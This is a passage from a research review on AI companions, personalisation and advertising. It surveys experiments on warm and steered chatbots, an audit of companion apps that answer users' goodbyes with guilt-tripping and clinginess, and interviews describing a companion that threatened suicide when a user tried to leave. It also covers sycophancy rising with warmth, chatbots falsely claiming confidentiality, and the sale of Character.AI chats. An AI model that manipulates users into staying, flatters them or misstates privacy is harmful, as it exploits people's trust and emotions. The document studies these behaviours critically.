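Surveys of companion users can't show whether a companion made people feel close to it or whether people who wanted closeness chose a companion. Kirk and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 2,028 British adults to chatbots that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship.

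They did this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that software adds to a language model's internal calculations. Adding the vector made the model, Llama 3.1 70B, joke, claim to have feelings and express an interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The trial used five strengths, from −1 to +1. Written instructions would have been simpler, but a user can undo them by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool. In simulated tests, such requests shifted models given written instructions by about four points on a ten-point scale, but shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point.

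Each person talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that received summaries of their earlier conversations. The table shows the differences, in points on scales from 0 to 100, between the warmer chatbots (strengths above zero) and the colder ones, and between personal and political conversations.

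| Measure | Warmer chatbot | Personal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with disclosing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |

A warm manner mainly changed how people felt about the chatbot, although on average they still saw it as more of a tool than a friend. It had a much smaller effect on reliance, which is the closest of these measures to influence because it includes acting on the AI's advice. Talking about personal matters increased both reliance and disclosure more than a warm manner did. The gap in disclosure between personal and political conversations grew from about 4 points in the first week to 9 in the fourth.

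People were fairly comfortable disclosing things whichever version they used (average score 68). A company may therefore be able to get personal information from people who use its chatbot for personal problems, even if the chatbot is not especially friendly.

People grew more attached to the chatbots even as the novelty wore off. In the first session, they found the warmer chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but the gap fell to 4 points by the twentieth. People also felt less understood as the month went on. Yet when each week's conversations ended, those with a warmer chatbot were 6 points sadder than those with a colder one, and that gap widened slightly.

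At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and 44% chose to spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye. The odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group that had used the AI only once, which implies that about 28% of that group said goodbye. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups.

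Most of the effects peaked at a strength of +0.5, and the warmest version put people off, so more warmth did not always produce more attachment. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about +0.28, so commercial chatbots may be fairly close to the most effective level.

Memory made surprisingly little difference. People noticed when their chatbot had it, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without. But they did not like it more or find it more engaging or helpful, and they rated it only 3 points higher as a friend. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, the warmer versions were rated 13 points more personalised, which suggests that people can mistake a friendly tone for knowledge of the user.

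The steering also made the model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at the coldest setting the researchers tried to 89% at the warmest, a slightly wider range than they used in the trial. This complicates the argument about trust, because a chatbot that gains people's trust by agreeing with them isn't changing their minds.

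### Disclosure and memory

Akbulut and colleagues' experiment focused on personalisation. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking a chatbot for advice about their relationships with other people. For one group, the chatbot had no information about them. For the second, it received summaries of the previous days' conversations, and for the third, it received a profile based on a long survey that included psychological questionnaires, hobbies and life events. The survey version is close to psychological targeting, except that people supplied the information themselves.

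People felt closer to the chatbot after each session in all three groups, and neither kind of personalisation sped this up. Personalisation made people less willing to take advice at first, by about 0.35 standard deviations with memory and 0.41 with the survey profile. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may feel intrusive if it seems to know someone before they have built any rapport.

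That explanation doesn't fit the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. It had received only the instructions on how to personalise its replies, so perhaps those instructions made the advice less appealing. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, fastest in the survey-profile group. The estimates imply that this group's shortfall had roughly halved by the fifth day.

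Memory does seem to have led people to disclose more personal information. The number of disclosures the researchers counted in people's messages rose by about 0.25 per session with memory and 0.16 without any personalisation. Averaged over the five days, the difference was small (3.3 disclosures per conversation compared with 3.0) and narrowly missed statistical significance. People whose chatbot had memory did not report disclosing more, so they may not have noticed. If the effect is real, memory could gradually improve the chatbot's profile of a user even when memory does not increase closeness.

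The experiment also included a small test of influence. After the last session, the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, and participants decided which suggestions to accept. Those who had used the chatbot with memory accepted on average about half a suggestion more when the suggestions were plausible, but no more when they were impossible. The result for plausible suggestions was exploratory and could easily be a fluke.

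By the end of the study, people were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking friends, acquaintances or experts. Participants in the memory and unpersonalised groups had become less comfortable asking other people. This could matter more for influence than anything a chatbot remembers, because someone who consults fewer people hears fewer objections. But every participant used an AI, so the experiment can't show how people would have answered after five days without one.

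Interviews suggest why remembering more might not help a persuader. In *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed 14 users of companions and virtual characters, eight of them about memory. One user liked it when a companion asked whether a batch of jasmine they had made had dried yet. But two days after the same user had been in a low mood, the companion asked "are you okay?" while they were happily singing karaoke. When another user wanted an iced drink, the companion repeated an old reminder to avoid cold things.

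An advertiser trying to reach the karaoke singer while they were in a low mood would have been two days late. ChatGPT's memory feature could cause a similar mistake, because it has recorded passing symptoms as permanent traits. A companion that talks to someone every day is more likely to judge their mood correctly than an advertiser with a list of Likes, but only if it gives more weight to today's messages than to its notes.

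### Warmth, agreement and trust

*Personalized to Persuade* reports an experiment on trust with 407 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about a fictional city planning an automatic flood barrier, and about experts who wanted to set money aside for the project's risks. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts were exaggerating. It used the same arguments with everyone, but some versions were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Some versions explained the arguments with analogies from the person's job, studies or hobbies, which the paper calls contextualisation.

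The plain assistant, with neither feature, was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or contextualisation alone weakened the assistant's effect on people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100. If the two losses had added up, an assistant with both features would have been about 14 points behind the plain one. It was only 3.6 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. The positive interaction therefore cancelled most of the combined loss but did not make the assistant more persuasive than the plain one.

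Contextualisation may have failed because it added about 21 words of analogy to each answer but no information about the budget. This explanation would fit the evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying relevant facts, but it does not explain why analogies did no harm when the assistant was warm. Perhaps people expect personal references from a friendly assistant and find them odd from a formal one.

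The assistant's style made no detectable difference to what people decided. With each version, between 54% and 60% of those who had at first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat.

Neither warmth nor contextualisation increased trust either. People who thought the assistant competent moved further from the experts, but among people who thought it equally competent, those who trusted it emotionally moved less. If the same is true of companions, affection for one may not make its arguments more convincing. However, participants answered the trust questions after making their decision, so the decision may have affected their answers. A few emojis from an unfamiliar assistant are also very different from a year-long relationship with a companion.

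Some companion-like behaviour lowers trust. Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026), in *COMPANIONSIM*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate 2,240 conversations in which a chatbot did things such as validate the user's feelings or claim to have emotions. They then asked 628 Americans, and later 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria, to rate the chatbots. In both studies, people liked a chatbot slightly less, and would rely on it slightly less for information, when it behaved like a companion. Claiming a relationship with the user, such as by calling them "my darling", consistently lowered ratings.

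The raters were reading fictional conversations that they had taken no part in. People may dislike reading affectionate messages meant for someone else but still enjoy receiving their own, so the study is better evidence about how companions look to outsiders than about how much their users trust them. It also suggests that a general assistant could lose credibility if it suddenly became affectionate with people who hadn't asked for it.

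Agreeing with people seems a more reliable way to gain their trust than matching their personality. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people spend three to five minutes discussing a topic, such as space exploration, with GPT-5. The researchers randomly gave the model an introverted or extraverted manner and an opinion for or against the topic. People rated the model as more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. Matching its personality to theirs had little or no effect, except that introverts rated the introverted model as less trustworthy and competent.

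Ratings of persuasiveness are weak evidence here, since people naturally find an argument convincing if they already accept its conclusion. But a companion that has agreed with someone for months might have built up trust that it could use when it recommends something new, and none of these single-session experiments tests that possibility.

### Manipulative replies to a goodbye

A chatbot can easily detect a goodbye, because doing so requires no profile of the user or estimate of their mood. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chat logs for goodbyes such as "ttyl" and found them in 12% to 23% of conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

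The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular companion apps, each after four exchanges of messages. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation and the researchers chose the goodbye from a list, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving. The share of manipulative replies was 59% at PolyBuzz, 57% at Talkie, 31% at Replika, 26.5% at Character.AI and 13.5% at Chai, an average of 37% across these five apps. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave no manipulative replies. Including it would lower the average to 31%.

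The audit shows that these replies are common, but it doesn't show that companies designed them. On several apps, the researchers talked to popular characters from the apps' catalogues, and a model playing a possessive character may object to a goodbye even if no one instructed it to keep users talking.

They then tested whether such replies work. In an experiment with 1,161 Americans, each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. People could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, saw one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply in that study was slightly less warm than the one in the experiment.

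| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Wish to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
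| Says it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, applies only to the number of messages. The most effective reply increased the time people stayed about sixfold, but this was still less than a minute and a half.

Most people who stayed did not want to. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 75% of users repeated that they were leaving, while 43% were polite about it. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after each of the five replies, but not why they stayed longer, probably because many wrote a quick objection and left. Curiosity explained part of the effect of replies that hinted at one more thing to say, while enjoyment and guilt did not explain any of the effects.

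The hint was the most effective reply, and although people recognised it as manipulative, it did not detectably increase their inclination to leave the app or criticise it to others. Pleading and grabbing the user's arm both increased that inclination. A company that tested replies on its users would therefore soon favour the hint, though people may react differently to an imaginary app than to a companion they have used for months.

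Closeness made little difference to these results. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The goodbye studies are therefore good evidence that timing matters, but they don't show that a relationship increases the influence. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt may need more than fifteen minutes to develop.

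### Users who tried to leave

Guilt and fear of loss do appear in interviews with people in longer relationships. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults from seven countries who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Most shared parts of their chat histories. Some used dedicated apps such as Replika, and others used ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek.

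One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support, but its farewell made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in again several years later, it told her it had missed her. A man who wanted to leave the app Kindroid went back because its animated characters waved and moved their mouths when they spoke. Another woman had to swear repeatedly to her companion that she loved it. She came to believe that companions might need company more than their users do, but she also recognised that her companion's messages were partly the platform's way of getting her to chat.

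The most extreme case involved a character on Character.AI that another user had based on someone in a book. It criticised a young woman's clothes and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her, but she ended the relationship, and the experience left her afraid to start another with an AI.

Chen and Hiniker argue that such behaviour exploits people's urge to look after relationships and serves the product at the user's expense. Their interviews show that fear of loss and a sense of duty can make it harder to leave, and that people pay for companions that seem to understand them. The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers recruited people through Reddit, RedNote and Discord and contacted others who had posted about their relationships. Users who deleted a companion without hesitation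 had little reason to take part.

A few of the stories are about decisions outside the relationship. One woman said she trusted her companion more and asked for its judgment more often after it told her that giving up when things got hard was a way of protecting herself. It also supported her when her parents objected to her going to a concert. Another woman, lonely while travelling, sent her companion a photo of where she was. It recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby and claimed to have eaten there on a business trip. She knew the business trip was invented, but she later found the restaurant.

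As far as anyone knows, no restaurant paid for that recommendation. But it combined a personal disclosure, loneliness and a trusted speaker, which are the conditions an advertiser would want.

### Opinions, votes and purchases

One anecdote can't show that the woman would have ignored the same suggestion from an ordinary chatbot. That would require an experiment that randomly varies how close people are to a chatbot, then measures how well it persuades them on someone else's behalf. No results from such an experiment appear to have been published.

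Kirk and colleagues have collected some of the data needed to test whether closeness increases influence. Every week, their participants talked with the chatbot about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. In the political conversations, the chatbot argued for British policies, and participants rated their support before and after. The researchers left the results of the weekly persuasion tasks for a separate manuscript and did not report the changes in policy support in the paper's main text.

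If people with a warmer chatbot gave more to charity, the reason could be their relationship with it or the wording of its request, which the steering vector would also change. The timing of the effect would help to separate these explanations, since warm wording should work in the first week, while an effect of the relationship should grow as people become more attached.

A cleaner design would give everyone a companion for a month or more, then randomly assign half to hear arguments from their own companion and half to hear the same arguments from a new chatbot with the same model and manner. Within each half, the chatbot would use what the person had disclosed about the topic in only some of the conversations. Comparing the companion with the new chatbot would measure the effect of the relationship, and comparing conversations with and without the disclosures would measure the personalisation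 gain. A control group would talk about something unrelated, to show how much people's views change without persuasion.

The companion would have to keep its other memories in every version. If it forgot the user's name, for example, the experiment would be measuring the effect of that forgetting. The new chatbot would also have to try to persuade the user in the first conversation, because it might not seem new for long. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, had 110 companion users talk once a week to a generic chatbot. By the third week, their views of it had begun to converge with their views of their own companions. This may mean relationships with chatbots form quickly, or that these users come to see any chatbot similarly.

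The researchers should measure actions as well as opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which people talked with an unfamiliar chatbot and were then asked whether they wanted to sign a real petition. A study of AI companions could measure petition signatures, donations and purchases made with the participant's own money.

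The study would also need to be large. If 40% of people signed after talking to a new chatbot and 45% after talking to their companion, researchers would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether disclosures increase a companion's influence more than a new chatbot's would take about twice as many people per group, if that difference was also 5 percentage points.

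Even a month may be too short. Kirk and colleagues' participants spent at most about three and a half hours with their chatbot, while several of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had been with a companion for more than a year. Researchers could recruit long-term users and, with their consent, add a persuasive message to a conversation with their companion, but the company that runs the companion would have to cooperate. Because these users may be very attached to their companions, the messages should promote only harmless causes, and the researchers would need to explain afterwards which words came from the experiment.

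## How deployed chatbots use conversations for advertising

Companies already use what people tell general-purpose AI assistants to choose which ads to show them. Meta has used conversations with Meta AI to choose ads on Facebook and Instagram since December 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. Both companies describe matching ads to topics and interests, not to personality or mood. The best public record of what user data a companion company holds comes from Character.AI's bankruptcy.

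### Ads in ChatGPT

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads can appear on the Free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, but not on the more expensive plans. Free users can turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and may lose features such as image generation. Tests began in the United States on 9 February 2026, and PPC Land reported in August that European users would start seeing ads later that month. According to PPC Land, OpenAI went in about three months from a closed pilot, in which advertisers had to spend at least $200,000, to a self-service system open to all US businesses.

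The ads usually appear below ChatGPT's answer. OpenAI's system chooses them using the current conversation and basic facts such as the user's general location and language. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* explains that someone who asks for help choosing a mattress may see an ad based on that question. With personalisation on, the system can also use past chats, ChatGPT's memory and the ads the user has clicked or hidden. Turning personalisation off doesn't remove the ads. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, and it promised to ask European users first.

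OpenAI's system ranks ads by relevance, expected outcomes and advertisers' bids. Like Meta's system, it could therefore exploit users' moods even if nobody has labelled them, but OpenAI's description is too general to show whether it does.

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, mental health and politics, and it doesn't accept political ads. These rules limit where an ad can appear, but it is less clear whether they limit the information used to choose it. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT about a week of bad sleep, the memory feature records it as a sleep disorder, and a month later he asks about mattresses. The mattress conversation isn't about health, so ChatGPT can show an ad in it, and OpenAI's help page lists no rule against using the remembered disorder to choose that ad. OpenAI says advertisers never receive health information, but its system could use the information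 without sharing it with them.

OpenAI infers one personal characteristic, age, when deciding who sees ads. Its age-prediction model uses signals such as typical times of use and general topics of conversation to identify users under 18, who then see no ads. This is meant to protect children, and age isn't a psychological trait, but OpenAI's advertising system already acts on an inference from users' behaviour.

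OpenAI says that ads do not change ChatGPT's answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter responses. The system can, however, use the whole conversation, including ChatGPT's answers, to choose ads. If OpenAI's account is true, it is not using the technique that worked best in the sponsored-book experiment, promoting products in the answers themselves. Outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's systems, but they could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads and check whether the answers favour advertisers.

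Some users can also message an advertiser through an ad, and the advertiser sees what they write. If a woman explains in a message why she doesn't want a heat pump, the seller learns which objection it needs to answer. Such information may matter more than the choice of ad.

### Uploaded customer lists

Advertisers can also upload email addresses or phone numbers, then show a campaign only to the matching users or exclude them from it, according to OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*. TechWyse's *ChatGPT Ads Get First-Party Audience Lists* reports that each list must match at least 25,000 users and that advertisers cannot see or select individuals.

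Customer lists uploaded by advertisers make psychological targeting possible even if OpenAI never infers a trait. A clothing shop could score its own customers for impulsiveness, upload the contact details of the 30,000 highest scorers and write an ad for them. OpenAI would receive only the contact details. AggregateIQ used the same method when it gave Facebook the names and email addresses of selected American voters.

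The minimum size prevents an advertiser from uploading a list of one person. An advertiser might still be able to target one person by including a list of 25,001 people and excluding 25,000 of them, unless OpenAI also checks how many people remain.

### Meta AI and other assistants

Meta announced in October 2025 that, from 16 December, text and voice conversations with Meta AI would affect the posts and ads people saw on its apps. In its example, someone who chats about hiking might later see ads for hiking boots. Meta said it would not choose ads based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, racial or ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. The change did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, people could adjust their ad preferences, but the only way to keep their conversations from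 being used was not to talk to Meta AI.

Meta's list of excluded topics does not include moods. Someone who writes that she has felt lonely since moving house hasn't obviously mentioned her health, and Meta's delivery system could learn that people who write such things respond to ads for dating apps. Meta's ads can also appear hours later in a different app, so users are less likely to connect them to the conversation than if they appeared directly below the answer, as in ChatGPT.

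Thirty-six organisations asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop Meta's plan, according to the Center for Digital Democracy. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and other groups complained that therapist characters on Character.AI and on Meta's AI Studio, where people create their own chatbots, falsely claimed to keep conversations confidential. Users who believe this will probably disclose more than those who expect ads based on what they say.

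Microsoft has shown ads in Copilot since 2023, when Copilot was called Bing Chat. Google sells ads alongside its AI-written search answers, though in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said there were no plans to put ads in the Gemini app. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads and paid product placements. Anthropic argued that even ads kept separate from the answers would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude. The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic relies more on business customers and has fewer free users to pay for.

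### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a US Justice Department filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026). The company behind it filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and its users' conversations became part of the assets it could sell. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reported that the sale would include data from more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Besides the chats, the data included IP addresses, location-related data and risk scores the company had assigned to users it flagged.

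The Consumer Federation of America wrote to the judge on 12 November that people tell these chatbots about family problems, mental health, political and religious beliefs, sexual orientation and financial worries, often in an "unguarded manner". *What the therapist bot heard* (Rijo, 2026) quotes its warning that data brokers, advertising technology companies and surveillance contractors could abuse the logs. The federation also argued that the company had built users' chats into its AI models, and that there was precedent for ordering companies to delete such models. The Federal Trade Commission had similarly required Kogan and Nix to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook data. The letter did not ask the court for any particular order.

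Many users had reason to think their conversations were private. In tests published in January 2026, the five most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters all told a researcher that the conversation was confidential. One chatbot wrote in testing, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." The language model that generated this sentence had no control over the company's records.

Character.AI's privacy policy told users "we do not sell personal information", according to the state attorneys general quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale*, but it also allowed the company to transfer their data if it sold the business. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the company argued the policy permitted the transfer. The company may be legally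 correct, but few people who confided in a therapist character would have expected their data to be transferred.

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a Delaware company formed the day before, to open the auction with a $10 million bid. The assets included chat content, advertising data and the accounts Character.AI used to earn money from third-party ads (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*). The contract required a court order letting the chats move without further consent, and Character.AI's user privacy assurances would expire when the sale closed (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*). The buyer made no commitments about privacy after the sale.

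Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale. The court appointed an independent monitor to review what would happen to users' data, according to *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a release from Oregon's Department of Justice. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge let a bid open the auction on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Character.AI identified Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

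Smirks and Pangs won Character.ai's auction with a bid that Character.ai valued at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.ai said the buyer would not receive any under-18 accounts or their data. It denied selling user data "to a data buyer" and said the chats would move with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale and had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

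The company's description is plausible, since a firm that wanted only the data would have little reason to take on an expensive app. But the buyer would own both the chats and the advertising accounts, and could use the chats to choose ads unless the court or the law prevented it. Excluding under-18 accounts doesn't protect children who registered as adults.

The cash price is about $1.30 for each of the roughly 19 million remaining US accounts, and it also covers the app, the brand and the AI models. Bidders would probably have offered more if they had been confident that intimate chat histories would make advertising much more profitable. Lawsuits and doubts about the right to use the data may also have kept the price down.

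### What is documented, possible and denied

The table applies the four steps of psychological targeting to these systems.

| Step | ChatGPT | Meta AI | Character.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Documented: the current chat and, with personalisation on, past chats and memory | Documented: text and voice conversations | Documented: chat histories and advertising data |
| Inferring a trait or mood | Documented for age only; possible for personality and mood | Documented for interests only; possible for personality and mood | Documented for risk scores only; possible for personality and mood |
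| Fitting the message | Documented: choosing an ad to suit the conversation. Denied: changing answers for advertisers | Documented: choosing ads to suit interests | Possible: choosing ads or replies to suit the user |
| Delivering it | Documented: ads near answers | Documented: ads on Facebook and Instagram | Documented: third-party ads; using chats to direct them is possible |

Language models can estimate some traits from conversations, though often badly, and all three companies hold conversations they could use for this. There is no public evidence, however, that a companion has used an inferred trait or mood to sell a product or promote a political view. The manipulative goodbyes are the closest documented behaviour, but they served only the companion apps themselves.

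Such targeting could be happening without outsiders knowing, since conversations are private and each user may see a different ad or recommendation. Auditors could look for it by creating many pairs of accounts, giving one account in each pair a history of cheerful conversations and the other a history of lonely ones, and then asking the same question about mattresses from both. If the two groups consistently received different ads, the system would be responding to something in the history, whether or not it had stored a label such as "lonely".

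### How revenue affects the incentives

A company pays for the computing power each conversation uses, so how it earns money affects whether it benefits from longer conversations. Suppose a companion costs 10 cents an hour to run. One user talks to it for two hours a day, which costs $6 a month, and another for ten minutes a day, which costs 50 cents a month. If both pay a $10 monthly subscription, the company makes $4 from the heavy user and $9.50 from the light one. If they pay nothing and ads bring in 15 cents an hour, the company makes $3 from the heavy user and 25 cents from the light one.

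A company that relies on subscriptions needs people to keep paying, even if they do not talk for hours. It has the strongest reason to exploit guilt or fear of loss when someone tries to cancel. Frequent conversation may still help the company if it makes people less likely to leave.

Start-ups may also want long conversations because heavy use impresses investors and possible buyers, even before it earns any money. Character.AI once projected annual revenue of $50 million from 20 million monthly users, or about $2.50 per user a year, according to *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures*. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that the company's income never covered its costs. A company in that position has good reason to seek more revenue from the conversations it already has, and Character.AI had made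 advertising deals with brands such as Yelp.

Advertising gives a company an incentive to prolong its chatbot's conversations, but also to steer them towards things people can buy. If the company keeps ads away from mental health, an hour-long conversation about grief earns no ad revenue, while a two-minute one about mattresses might earn a click. The incentive to steer people towards shopping would exist even if advertisers couldn't influence the chatbot's answers. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user and doesn't optimise for time spent, which would rule out both steering people and prolonging their conversations.

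Commissions on sales would give a company a more direct reason to persuade. If a company earned money only when someone bought a mattress, its chatbot would be in much the same position as the one told to promote sponsored books, but it might also have a record from earlier conversations of how badly the customer had been sleeping.

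## Tests of warnings and labels, and the legal limits on profiling

A user whose companion earns commissions could get help noticing and resisting the sales pitch, or the law could stop the company from making it. Researchers have tested several kinds of help, and some work well against persuasive chatbots. But none of the experiments below involved a companion that people already felt close to.

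### Warnings on targeted ads

Carrella and colleagues recruited people who scored in the top or bottom 30% for openness and showed each the text of 15 real British political ads, ten of which matched the reader's openness. A pop-up covered five of the matching ads until the reader closed it. In the second and third studies, the pop-up carried a warning that the ad "appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you" and that this was probably because of psychological microtargeting. The table shows the average persuasiveness ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

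| Study | People | Mismatched ads | Matching ads | Matching ads with pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

The pop-up made a statistically significant difference only in the third study, where it removed roughly a third of the matching ads' advantage. Carrella and colleagues treat this difference as practically zero because it lies within a margin of 0.126 points. That margin is wide, since the whole advantage was only about 0.15 to 0.2 points. The warnings failed to eliminate the advantage, but the data do not show that they had no effect.

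The design may also have hidden part of the effect. Participants learned about microtargeting during the study and knew that some targeted ads would carry no pop-up, so they may have become warier of all the ads. Carrella and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Participants knew their personality scores came from a questionnaire they had filled in themselves, which people find more acceptable than having a platform infer their traits. Some may also have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the ad suited them.

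### Warnings about persuasive chatbots

Warnings have worked much better against chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to a language model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short message explaining that such models can sound confident without being balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The message reduced the change in people's views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%), or about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

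In the second of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the model would argue for, but this worked no better than the general message. Neither warning significantly reduced people's trust in generative AI, so the message doesn't seem to have worked by making them suspicious of every chatbot.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) compared two kinds of disclosure among 1,500 British adults who talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second saw a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

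| Disclosure | Shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label failed because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of every group realised this, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The instructions gave people new information and made them less accepting of the campaign's methods, so a company that had to publish such instructions might become more careful about what it put in them.

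### Why the results differ

Carrella and colleagues measured whether a pop-up warning removed the extra appeal of a matching ad, while the chatbot experiments measured whether a warning reduced the whole persuasive effect. A warning could halve both the 10-point gain from a personalised message and the 9-point gain from a generic one, and the personalised message would still be more persuasive. To test whether warnings reduce the extra gain from personalisation, researchers would have to vary both the warning and the profile in the same chatbot experiment.

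The content of the warnings probably matters too. People already know that a political ad is trying to persuade them, and a note about its style gives them no reason to doubt its claims. A chatbot can pass for a neutral adviser, so learning that it has a hidden aim gives people a reason to question its claims. The two sets of studies also measured different outcomes, with one measuring ratings of ads and the other measuring opinions.

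This explanation doesn't fit the sponsored-book experiment, where labels and a warning did not significantly reduce how often people chose sponsored books, perhaps because few people cared which book they got. Earlier research reviewed by Wei and colleagues also found that disclosure changes how people judge AI-written content more readily than what they choose or share.

### Warnings during the conversation

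Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that flags manipulative replies as they appear. Their 488 participants asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging someone towards risky decisions when they asked about managing money. After its third reply, half the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, tags marked the manipulative replies, and participants could click to see the tactic and the hidden motive. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it.

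The interface could read the chatbot's plan for each tactic, which no real interface would be able to do. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels matched those of two human judges barely more often than chance, and the judges agreed only moderately with each other. Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the flags would make people reject honest advice.

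*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested an animated dog that warned people talking to a chatbot when a classifier detected tactics such as flattery or favouring a brand. Among 150 people in five groups, those without the dog followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations. Immediate warnings lowered this to 53.7%. Warnings that required a written response, and briefings before the conversation, made no significant difference, but with about 30 people per group the study could have missed a moderate effect.

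Participants could also flag manipulation, but 80% never did so correctly. The immediate warnings changed people's behavior but did not make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. A tool that relies on users to report a manipulative companion would therefore miss most cases.

### Recognising messages aimed at oneself

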